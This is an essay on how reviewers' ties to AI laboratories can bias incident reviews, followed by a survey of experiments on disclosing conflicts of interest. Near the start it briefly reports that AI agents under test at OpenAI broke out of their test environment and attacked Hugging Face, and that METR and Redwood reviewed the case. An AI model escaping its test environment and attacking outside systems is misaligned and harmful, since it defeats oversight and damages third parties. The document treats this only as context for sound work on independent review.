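# Handling Insider Bias in Independent Reviews of AI Lab Safety Failures

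## What an incident review is, and how a reviewer's ties can bias it

An incident review is an inquiry into what happened in a safety failure, why it happened, and what should change. Airlines and hospitals have long experience with such reviews. Artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, have little, and few people outside them are able to review their failures. Many of these people used to work at a laboratory, might like to work at one, have friends there, or need its cooperation for their next project. Insider bias occurs when such ties skew a reviewer's judgment, deliberately or not.

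In July 2026, several models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released a 37-page account on August 26, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis the same day. The outside groups had to interpret the logged actions and reasoning of more than a thousand AI agents, which a general-purpose inquiry judge would not be equipped to do. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that laboratories' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on the details of how they trained them. To follow those arguments, METR has to compete with the laboratories for the people it hires.

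The knowledge that qualifies reviewers tends to come with ties that can bias them. Auditing has the same problem. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) disagree, for reasons discussed below, with optimists who think the conflict does little harm. The optimists argue that people with a stake in a matter are often the ones who know most about it, and that most professionals are honest.

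The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) acknowledged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that a laboratory has the access to review itself. But it warned that organisations may be more lenient with themselves than an outsider would be, and that the public will not keep trusting results without independence.

### Four tasks, unequally exposed

A full review has four tasks. The reviewer first establishes which system did what, when, and with whose permission, and then works out the causes. Next, the reviewer judges whether engineers and managers acted as competent people in their position should have, and finally recommends changes.

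The later tasks leave more room for bias because they involve more discretion. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee on medical ethics says that an outside interest is more likely to sway the result when a person has more latitude, and less likely when the work closely follows standard methods. A timestamp in a log is the same for every reviewer, and a second reader can check it, but identifying causes takes more judgment. Suppose a model under test attacks an outside server. One reviewer traces the attack to a broken test that gave the model an impossible task, another to training that rewarded persistence, and a third to managers who did too little to isolate the test. All three may be right, and whichever cause the report lists first will decide who looks responsible. To judge conduct, a reviewer needs some standard of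 reasonable care, but the NTIA noted that AI has no consensus standards to audit against, so an auditor may end up weighing many factors at once. Recommendations are the most exposed to bias, because carrying them out takes the laboratory's money or time and they rest on guesses about what would have helped.

A reviewer's ties can also bias the factual findings, because somebody chooses which facts to look for. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which analyzes the Hugging Face attack, the investigators answered seven mostly factual questions that they had agreed with OpenAI. They did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair. A narrow remit like that keeps reviewers away from the judgments that a tie could bias most, but it also means that no outsider makes those judgments.

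### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest is a tie or stake that could sway a person's judgment on a matter they are trusted to judge, whether or not it does. The National Academies committee defines it in terms of a primary interest and a secondary interest. The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, which for an incident reviewer is an accurate account of the failure. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues, and most of these are legitimate. The conflict is the set of circumstances that creates a risk of the secondary interest getting too much weight, so saying that a reviewer has one describes their situation and does not accuse them of wrongdoing.

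People in that position often resent the label and ask others to judge them by their work. The committee answered that most people who depend on a professional's decision cannot assess it, and that the few who can may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. Inquiring into motives would be intrusive and would seldom settle anything. This answer applies even more strongly to an AI incident, because the laboratory holds the logs and hardly anyone outside can repeat the analysis.

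Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee looked at the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person had, and then at how much harm a biased judgment could do and whether anyone would hold the person to account. A speaking fee from years ago and a current consulting contract are both conflicts, but a sensible rule would treat them differently. The committee even allowed that a scientist who holds the patent on a promising treatment might help design its first trial, if nobody else could make sure that doctors used it safely. It meant this as a rare exception, but in a field with few experts such exceptions could easily become normal, and this accounts for much of the difficulty in staffing AI incident reviews.

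A reviewer is independent in fact if they are unbiased, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider would have no grounds to suspect bias. The accounting profession requires both of auditors, who certify companies' books for investors. The International Federation of Accountants explains in *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the profession's international code of ethics, that a state of mind free from influence "is not enough", and that an auditor must also appear independent to a reasonable and informed third party.

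A reviewer can be independent in one of these senses but not the other. A former employee may review an old employer fairly and still convince nobody, while a stranger with no visible tie may have a strong private reason to want a certain answer. Rules can only address what is visible, which tempts a profession to work on looking independent. Moore and colleagues argue that American accounting did this for decades, responding to scandals with new committees and more peer review but not with the reforms that might have made auditors less biased.

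The National Academies committee objected to the phrase "appearance of a conflict." It reasoned that all conflicts are a matter of appearance, since outsiders never see motives, and that a separate category for merely perceived conflicts invites accusations from people who know nothing about the case. The committee disagrees with the accountants less than this suggests. The accountants imagine an observer who is informed as well as reasonable, so they don't count suspicions that knowing the facts would dispel.

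### Five kinds of tie

Rules on reviewers' ties usually cover money and equity. A reviewer who owns shares in a laboratory loses money if the review is damning. Fees raise a similar worry, and AI evaluators disagree about whether to accept them. METR takes no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for risks such as scheming against their developers, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Money gets this attention because it is easy to count. The National Academies committee said it did not think financial gain was necessarily more corrupting than other interests.

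Both past and prospective employment can bias a reviewer. A researcher who left a laboratory in the spring and reviews it in the autumn may be judging systems they helped build. One who hopes for a job there has a reason to seem reasonable to the people who hire. Moore and colleagues consider the movement of staff between auditor and client about the most effective way to give the two a common identity, and the same presumably happens when evaluators and laboratories recruit from the same pool.

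Friendship and family are harder to write rules for. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, and discloses the tie when the reporter writes about the wider industry. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* limits disclosure to romantic and financial relationships, so friendships stay private. This is understandable, because a full list of friends would be intrusive and very long. But in a small professional community, friendship is also the tie a reviewer is most likely to have.

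Shared beliefs are the most debatable kind of tie. METR states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, afterwards called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post she labelled as her personal view. Someone who already expects AI systems to slip out of control may see a pattern where a sceptic sees a badly built test. But the evidence may support the belief, and a reviewer with no opinion about AI risk has probably not thought about it much. Beliefs can also tie a reviewer to a laboratory, for instance if both are convinced that careful companies must stay at the front of the field. Such beliefs are hard to classify as conflicts of interest, and a rule that excluded people for their opinions would leave nobody to do the review. They matter more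 for choosing the mix of people on a panel than for deciding whether any one person is eligible.

The fifth kind is access dependence, a reviewer's reliance on the reviewed organisation's goodwill for data, premises or future invitations. METR, for example, disclosed in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its investigators knew their review might discourage laboratories from inviting outsiders in again. It said this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though the investigators stand by their claims and conclusions. This motive is partly public-spirited, because future reviews are worth having, so a reviewer will find it harder to distrust than a wish for money.

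Accountants sort the problem differently, by how a tie causes bias. IFAC names five threats: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. These roughly match the five ties. Shares and job hopes fall under self-interest, checking one's own old work is self-review, and friendship creates familiarity. A shared cause is close to advocacy, and dependence on access is somewhat like intimidation, even when nobody makes a threat.

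Any of these ties can also turn a reviewer against a laboratory. An employee who left after a quarrel may want to see the old managers exposed, and a shareholder in a rival company gains from a harsh verdict. A commentator who has predicted disaster for years has a reputation that depends on being right. Rules that screen only for friends of the laboratory will miss such people, who may well be the most eager to take part.

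### Corruption and motivated judgment

A reviewer can be corrupt, knowingly distorting the truth for a reward, or can fall into motivated judgment, sincerely weighing the evidence but reaching a conclusion that suits their own interests. Economists' models of auditing long assumed corruption, with an auditor deciding whether to collude with a client. Moore and colleagues think unconscious bias is far more common than deliberate corruption.

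They describe a process in which people first attend to evidence for the conclusion they would like to reach, then give extra scrutiny to contrary evidence they cannot ignore and read ambiguous evidence in the direction they prefer. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, found that this selective weighing leads people to self-serving views of what counts as a fair settlement. Feldman (2018) adds that people may not notice they have a conflict of interest.

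A reviewer might find that an engineer saw a warning two days before an accident and took it for a false alarm. If the reviewer were an old colleague of the engineer, they would remember how many false alarms such systems raise and call the mistake understandable. A reviewer whom the lab had dismissed would focus on the fact that this alarm was real, and call the mistake negligence. Both judgments would be honest and based on true facts.

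An experiment in forensic psychology directly tested whether experts favour the side that hires them. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini, with colleagues, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the case files of sexual offenders for risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had, but every expert got the same four files, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, though not every expert showed this bias. In the published study, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the gap between the groups reached 0.85 standard deviations, which is large by the conventions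 of psychology.

The experts used two scoring tools that rely on the scorer's judgment to different degrees, which matters for the four tasks of a review. The PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy, requires the scorer to judge, for example, whether a person is "glib". The Static-99R leaves less to the scorer's impression. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog post on the experiment, reports a stronger effect on the PCL-R. On the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. We would expect this if bias grows with discretion. But this is a single experiment about courtrooms, where experts know they have a side, while an incident reviewer has no formal side. Still, the effect appeared even though the experts' tie was only a short paid consultation with a hint of more work to come.

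Murrie and Boccaccini then sent the experts their scores so that they could compare themselves with the others. Perhaps more worryingly, the experts still thought the problem lay with other experts, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Honesty does not cure this, because an honest person has already looked for bias in themselves and found none. Punishment does little more, since it deters only people who know they are doing wrong. An investigator who searches a reviewer's emails for proof of corrupt intent will find none if, as Moore and colleagues point out, no such intent existed. Rewards for accuracy may not be enough either. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's ties swayed their judgments even when they had clear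 incentives to be objective. A sincere declaration of impartiality is therefore weak evidence of it, and remedies have to change the reviewer's situation.

### The remedies

Eight remedies recur across the professions that have faced this problem. Several of them use up people, which matters where qualified people are scarce.

- Disclosure: the reviewer tells readers about the conflicts and leaves them to allow for any bias.
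- Recusal: a conflicted person withdraws from a decision, or from the part of it that the conflict touches.
- Cooling-off period: a rule imposes a gap between working for an organisation and reviewing it, or the reverse.
- Rotation: reviewers change at fixed intervals, so that nobody grows too close to one organisation or spends years defending their own earlier leniency.
- Payer separation: someone other than the reviewed organisation chooses the reviewer and pays the bill directly.
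- Blinding: the organisers hide from the reviewer whose work or conduct is at issue, which is easier with a batch of transcripts than with an incident that made the news.
- Mixed panel: people with different ties and beliefs, including some from outside the field, reach the findings together.
- Back-check: a second reviewer, free of the first one's conflicts, independently repeats a sample of the work.

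## Laboratory experiments on disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies to apply, and it excludes nobody. But Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, lists three conditions for it to protect readers. Readers must be able to estimate how far the conflict has influenced the judgment, they must be able to correct for that influence, and the disclosure must not do new damage that they fail to correct.

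Experimenters have been testing these conditions for two decades, mostly by paying people small sums to guess a number with help from an adviser who has a reason to mislead them. Disclosure left people worse off in some experiments and helped them in others. Differences in how the experiments were set up can explain much of the disagreement.

### The coin jars

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published the best-known of these experiments in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and made each an adviser or an estimator. Over six rounds, the students estimated the value of six jars of coins, worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value on a slip of paper, and the experimenter shuffled the slips and gave one to each estimator. Estimators then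 saw the jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds and wrote down their own estimate.

An estimator earned $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, and less for larger errors, down to nothing for an error of more than $5. The advisers' pay depended on their group:

- Aligned pay: advisers earned on the same scale as estimators, and the slip told the estimators so.
- Hidden conflict: advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. Estimators did not know this.
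- Disclosed conflict: advisers had the same incentive to inflate, but a note in large bold type, directly under the suggested value, told estimators about it.

Advisers also wrote down privately what they thought each jar was really worth, and earned a bonus if they were close. The true values averaged $18.16. Cain gives these averages for each group:

| | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
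|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers / estimators | 24 / 27 | 22 / 26 | 21 / 27 |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $3.30 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $7.10 more than they believed. Estimators who were told of the conflict made larger errors and earned about a fifth less than those who were not, while their advisers earned about a quarter more. The difference in errors was statistically significant, but the differences in pay just missed the usual threshold.

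People tend to undervalue jars of coins, which complicates these results. The inflated advice pulled the average estimate up to $18.14, almost exactly the jars' average true value. The estimators still lost money because their guesses varied widely and were wrong on individual jars. Cain therefore rescored the errors against what advisers with aligned pay privately thought the jars were worth. On that measure, the average error rose from $4.52 with a hidden conflict to $6.20 with a disclosed one. This supports the original interpretation, but the task is not ideal, because bad advice can lead to the right answer by accident.

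### Why the estimators discounted too little

The estimators did take some notice of the warning. The average gap between the advice and the estimate was $3.61 with aligned pay and $7.64 with a disclosed conflict, so they allowed for about $4 of extra bias. But the advice was $7.68 higher in the disclosed group than in the aligned group. The discount offset about half of that increase, and the estimates ended up 28% higher.

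The warning had even less effect when compared with the hidden conflict. Advice was inflated by an extra $4.00 when the warning was given, but the gap between the advice and the estimates widened by only $2.47, which was not statistically significant. To be no worse off with the warning, an estimator would have had to subtract the full extra $4, and the slip did not include that figure.

Cain starts from a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a reader who knows the adviser's incentives gives the advice less weight the further their interests diverge. In practice, the reader has to guess how tempting the adviser finds the money and how much the adviser cares about professional duty. Most people also think of a conflict as a motive for lying, so they underestimate the bias of advisers who believe what they are saying. And they make exceptions for people they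 know. Patients accept that a conflict might sway doctors in general, but few can imagine it swaying their own.

Readers who decide to ignore the advice may still be swayed by it because of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to drift towards a number they have just seen. Cain and Moore tested whether a warning prevents this. They showed 112 students suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low before asking them factual questions, such as the population of the United States. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up, others that it came from a person trying to push it down, and others that the number was random. A last group got a vague warning, like the small print in a broker's report, that the source might have wanted to sway them "one way or another". The suggested answers strongly affected what the students wrote, and none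 of the four warnings made a detectable difference.

Practice did not help the estimators with the coin jars either. The experimenter announced the jar's true value after each of the last three rounds, and estimators earned slightly less in those rounds than in the earlier ones. As Cain says, three rounds are too few to learn much from.

A second experiment in the dissertation, on house prices, removed several of these weaknesses. It involved 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators received a full description of each house and kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time estimators clearly reacted to the warning, discounting the advice by about $26,000 on average, up from about $11,000 without disclosure. But the average advice also rose, from about $236,000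 to $255,000, and the estimators' pay fell by more than a third. Their estimates were also higher with disclosure, though not significantly. The inflated advice led people away from the truth, so the objection to the coin-jar experiment does not apply here.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports four follow-up studies. The first two examined why advisers give worse advice after disclosing a conflict, and the third confirmed that disclosure backfires when readers discount the advice too little. The fourth found that it helps readers to see biased advice placed directly beside unbiased advice and contrasted with it. For incident reviews, this is an argument for commissioning a second opinion rather than a more detailed conflict statement, which would give readers nothing to compare the first opinion with.

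### Why the advisers exaggerated more

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the reader to discount the advice exaggerates it to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which people who have done something creditable feel free to behave worse afterwards. Here the creditable act is disclosing the conflict. An adviser who would feel guilty about misleading a trusting stranger may feel that it is acceptable to mislead one who knows about the conflict.

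Moral licensing and strategic exaggeration are hard to tell apart, because both predict more biased advice after disclosure. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found one fairly clean sign of licensing. In its experiments, which paired strangers, an adviser recommended one of two lotteries, and advisers with a conflict got a prize only if their partner chose the worse one. Advisers who succeeded then picked a lottery for themselves in private, so this choice had no strategic value. When the conflict had stayed hidden, only 33% took the better lottery, as though the others wanted to believe in their own advice. When they had disclosed the conflict, 62% took the better lottery. In a repeat with larger prizes, however, the difference was smaller (44% against 65%) and not statistically significant. Disclosure also did not clearly worsen the advice itself. In the first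 experiment, 77% of advisers recommended the worse lottery when the conflict was hidden and 88% when they disclosed it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The wider research on moral licensing has also replicated poorly. *Moral Licensing* (2024), by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, including Moore, reports replications of studies drawn at random from that literature, with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. In 20% of the replications, good behaviour led to more good behaviour instead. All the replications took place online, and none covered disclosure. Still, moral licensing now looks like a weak basis for explaining why disclosure backfires. Strategic exaggeration could explain it without moral licensing, since it requires only an adviser who wants a certain result and expects resistance.

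### Less trust, more compliance

The lottery experiments were mainly about the person receiving the advice. The first involved 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. Each lottery had a list of small prizes, and the roll of a die determined the prize. In a trial run, 98% of people preferred the first of the two lists. The choosers could read both lists, so they did not need the adviser's expertise. They chose while the adviser watched.

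When the adviser's conflict was hidden, 42% of choosers took the worse lottery, compared with 76% when the adviser disclosed it. After disclosure, choosers trusted the adviser less and were less pleased with their choice, but they also felt more uncomfortable about turning the advice down. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. A chooser who learns that the adviser gains from one option takes this as a request for a favour, and finds it hard to refuse in person. Raising the top prize from a $20 voucher to a $50 one did not make people more resistant. With the larger prize, 30% took the worse lottery when the conflict was hidden and 75% when it was disclosed.

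Further experiments showed where the pressure came from. When the organisers gave the warning instead of the adviser, the share of choosers taking the worse lottery fell from 75% to 53%, although their trust in the advice did not change. The adviser's knowledge of the warning also mattered. The share was 77% when advisers disclosed the conflict themselves, 60% when the organisers disclosed it with the adviser's knowledge, and 43% when the adviser did not know. Privacy also reduced the pressure. Of the choosers who had heard a disclosure, 71% took the worse lottery in front of the adviser, but only 41% stuck with it once the adviser had left and they could reconsider. Some pressure remained in private. Among people who made their only choice there, 42% took the worse lottery after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one.

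### When disclosure helped

In all these experiments the organisers imposed the conflict, and the adviser could do nothing about it. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) changed this in *Nothing to Declare*. Their advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. Advisees saw nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within ten. The adviser earned the most, $10, if the guess was at least 100 too high.

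In the first of their three experiments, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest, and disclosure backfired as before. Advisers overstated the number of dots by 29 on average when the conflict was hidden and by 92 when it was disclosed. Advisees who read the disclosure reported less trust, but their guesses were still about 100 too high on average, so overall they had not discounted the advice.

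In the second experiment, advisers could refuse the conflict and earn $5 for an accurate guess instead. When the conflict would stay secret, 63% of advisers accepted it, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average ($1.79) than those who accepted it ($3.33). Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

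The third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, repeated the result and added a group who could choose whether to disclose. 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was voluntary. Everyone who refused the conflict chose to disclose that they had. But the experimenters also told advisees whenever an adviser had decided not to disclose, which made silence look suspicious. Readers outside a laboratory are less likely to notice when nothing has been disclosed. Sah and Loewenstein mention research finding that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some of the audience does not wonder why there were no reviews.

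In the third experiment, disclosure made almost no difference to the advisers who accepted the conflict. They overstated the number of dots by 144 when the conflict was secret and by 146 when they had to disclose it. The researchers suspect that disclosing a conflict makes people feel free to give biased advice only when they can tell themselves they had no choice about having it. If that is right, disclosure is most likely to backfire when a reviewer has a tie that is nobody's fault and cannot be undone, such as a past job.

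Church and Kuang (2009) studied punishment in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*. They put 202 students into pairs of one investor and one adviser. The investor decided how much to stake on predicting a hidden number, and the adviser, who knew more about the number, earned a bonus that grew with the investor's prediction. The adviser got no bonus if the investor staked nothing, and so had a reason to look trustworthy. In some sessions, the investor could also give up 10 points to fine the adviser 25 points for advice that was off by more than 10.

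When the conflict was hidden, the advice was off by 20 points on average, whether or not the investor could impose a fine. With disclosure alone it was off by 15, which was not a significant improvement, though there was no sign that disclosure backfired. With disclosure and fines together it was off by 10, and the average error in investors' own predictions fell from 22 or 23 points to 14. The threat of a fine seems to have been enough, because only 15% of investors in that group imposed one. Investors did better because the advice was better, as those in every group moved only a few points away from the advice they received.

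Reputation has a less certain effect. In *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, Koch and Schmidt (2010) replicated the finding that disclosure can backfire, but the effect shrank and could reverse as people gained experience and had a reputation to protect. They also found that leaving conflicts undisclosed can help reputations to form. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) used the coin-jar task again with advisers who had to consider their reputations. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the bias worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

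Other experiments found little effect either way. Ismayilov and Potters reported in 2013 that disclosing an adviser's interest neither hurt nor helped. *Unintended Effects of Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Stoll, 2020) tested disclosure together with educating the recipient of the advice, and the results did not support the hypotheses. A few advisers had given extreme figures, so Stoll analysed the data in three ways. Signs of backfiring appeared when the outlying figures were trimmed to a set distance from the median, but policy should not be based on an effect that depends on how the analyst treats a few people's figures.

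The evidence that readers discount conflicted advice too little is stronger than the evidence that disclosure makes advisers give worse advice. Readers discounted too little in the experiments on coins, houses and dots, and also in Church and Kuang's, where disclosure did no harm. Disclosure made advice worse in only some designs, and several of the clearest demonstrations come from one overlapping group of researchers, though Koch and Schmidt replicated the effect independently.

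### Sincere bias

Sunita Sah, whose experiments with dots and lotteries are described above, argued in 2019 that disclosing a conflict can also remind advisers of a professional norm. Where the norm is to put clients first, that reminder may make their advice less biased.

Cain and Banker (2020) reject much of this optimism in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An investor can fine an adviser for a number that is plainly too high, but a patient cannot fine a doctor who honestly prefers the drug of a company that pays for the doctor's lectures.

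This is a serious objection for incident reviews, where the most likely bias is the motivated kind described earlier. But it also applies to the experiments that found harm. The coin-jar advisers in the disclosed group knowingly exaggerated, since they privately thought the jars were worth about $17 and told people $24. Their private estimates, the closest thing in the experiment to a reviewer's honest opinion, were nearly the same whether the conflict was hidden or disclosed. A reviewer who sincerely believes that an old colleague made an understandable mistake isn't exaggerating on purpose, so there is no deliberate exaggeration for disclosure to reduce or increase. For this kind of bias, the experiments give little reason to expect disclosure to make the reviewer better or worse. They do suggest that readers will allow for too little of the bias.

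### A named reviewer and a public report

Whether the adviser could avoid the conflict made the most difference in these experiments, and a reviewer can avoid some ties but not others. A reviewer can sell shares, turn down a fee or promise not to take a job at the laboratory for some years. A rule that makes such ties public gives them a reason to do so, and METR's refusal of money from AI companies is the sort of choice such a rule would reward. Nobody can undo a past job, and few people would give up a friendship for the sake of a report. With those ties, the reviewer is like the coin-jar advisers, who had to disclose a conflict they could not drop. Having to print the reviewer's ties on the first page might still lead whoever appoints the reviewer to look for someone with fewer, although none of these experiments tested that.

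Sanctions do not transfer well from these experiments to incident reviews. Church and Kuang's investors could punish bad advice because the experimenters knew the hidden number and had decided in advance how large an error counted as bad. An incident review has a comparable standard for the timeline of events, but not for causes or blame. A back-check would restore some of the threat of punishment if the reviewer knew about it beforehand.

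A named reviewer has more reputation at stake than an anonymous student, which ought to help, but the effect depends on whose opinion matters to the reviewer. Advisers who compete in experiments compete for the people who will rely on their advice. An incident reviewer may instead depend on the laboratory for the next invitation, and a reputation there for being reasonable is different from a public reputation for accuracy. Research on moral licensing also gives a reason to doubt that publicity helps. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, treats licensing as partly a matter of reputation and predicts a larger effect when other people are watching. On that view, a reviewer who disclosed their ties publicly may feel freer afterwards than one who did so privately.

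Readers of a public report should mostly escape the pressure to comply, because they do not meet the reviewer face to face and can reject the conclusions in private. Officials, journalists and researchers who know the reviewer are more exposed to it, and in a small field they may be the readers who matter most. The lottery experiments suggest an easy precaution, which is to have the publisher or the commissioning body state the reviewer's ties. Readers then get the same information without the implied request.

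Strategic exaggeration could take a different form in incident reviews. The coin-jar advisers gained by suggesting higher numbers. A reviewer who expects readers to suspect favouritism might exaggerate in the laboratory's favour to offset that suspicion, or might write a harsher report to prove their independence. Church and Kuang's advisers had a reason to look unbiased, because they lost their bonus if the investor walked away, and disclosure did not make their advice worse. It is hard to say which motive would be stronger for a reviewer who hopes for a job at the laboratory but faces a critical audience. The experiments also used single advisers, whereas incident reviews usually come from teams. Extrapolating from research on groups, Cain expected teams of advisers to be more self-interested, because members favour one another over outsiders.

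Readers of an incident report would probably find it harder to adjust for bias than the student estimators did. The estimators knew which way their advisers wanted to push them and only had to lower a number. A statement that a reviewer worked at the laboratory until last year does not tell readers whether the reviewer left on good terms, and so which way the bias is likely to run. Readers also cannot adjust a causal explanation by a percentage. Cain thought that disclosure would help people who repeatedly meet the same kind of conflict, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers, and a regulator or a rival laboratory's safety team might be in that position. However, even these readers cannot adjust for questions that a reviewer friendly to the laboratory did not ask.

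## Trials of disclosure with patients, doctors and journal reviewers

The students in the coin-jar experiment had a few dollars at stake. Other researchers have tested disclosure on people with more at stake, including peer reviewers judging real manuscripts, patients about to see their own doctors, and doctors prescribing drugs. The reviewers and patients mostly noticed the disclosures, but hardly any changed their judgment. Doctors changed what they prescribed when their payments were about to become public.

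### Peer reviewers at a medical journal

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomised trial at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, a leading journal in its specialty. Authors who submit a paper fill in a standard form about grants, fees, shares and other ties. Reviewers normally see neither the form nor the authors' names. Between June 2014 and January 2018, the researchers emailed the authors' answers to about half of the reviewers, within a day of sending them the manuscript. They chose at random whether the first reviewer of each manuscript would receive the answers and then alternated, which let them compare the verdicts of informed and uninformed reviewers on the same paper.

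The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers. Its main outcome was the reviewer's rating of how desirable the paper was for publication, from 1 to 5. The main analysis used the 888 manuscripts that had at least one completed review of each kind:

| Manuscripts | Number | Rating with disclosure | Rating without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 888 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
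| Authors reported a conflict | 319 | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Authors reported none | 569 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

If reviewers had discounted conflicted work, the difference in the second row would be negative. In an earlier study, the journal's editors said it typically took a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper, so the trial was large enough to rule out a discount that would have mattered to them. Reviewers also rated seven narrower aspects of each paper, and only one of those ratings differed by more than the margin of error. That difference was again in the authors' favour, but with eight measures it could easily be due to chance.

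In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the disclosure remembered seeing it. On average, reviewers agreed that conflicts of interest are a serious problem in medical research and that they had known how the disclosure should affect their review. Yet when the researchers asked what score they would have given in the other group, the average moved only from 2.69 to 2.67. Of the 221 reviewers who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said the disclosure had not affected their comments at all.

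John and colleagues suspect that reviewers lacked guidance on how to respond to disclosures. A reviewer who learns of an important conflict could recommend rejection, scrutinise the methods or ask for another expert, and there is no agreement on which to do. *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), published by UCSF, the university of one of the researchers, gives the same explanation.

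The survey suggests another explanation, that reviewers could tell which papers had a declared conflict but mostly did not think the conflicts were significant. Asked whether the authors had significant conflicts, reviewers averaged 2.11 for papers with a declared conflict and 1.35 for the others, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The reviewers may have been right, since the form asked about any grant, and more of the papers with a declared conflict reported government money (27%) than company money (22%). The 115 papers with company money showed no discount either, although the researchers warn that this comparison was too small to settle much.

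Magnus Løberg of the University of Oslo objected in Tidsskriftet, a Norwegian medical journal, that people take quality to mean that the work was done correctly, and that knowing about a conflict might instead lower a paper's credibility. The distinction is fair, but one of the narrower ratings came close to measuring credibility. It covered whether the authors had presented and interpreted their results objectively and accurately, and it averaged 3.19 with disclosure and 3.16 without.

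### Discounting by label

Doctors did react to a disclosure in an earlier experiment, which Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) in 2012. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, the researchers gave 269 American internists short summaries of fictional trials testing fictional drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Each doctor read three summaries, which differed in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they listed the funder as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), listed it as a large drug company, or didn't mention one. In the drug-company version, the lead author also had a financial tie to the company, according to NEJM's summary for clinicians.

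The doctors recognised the more rigorous trials and trusted them more. But they had less confidence in company-funded trials than in others of the same rigour, and were less willing to prescribe the drug being tested. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that they marked down industry-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies".

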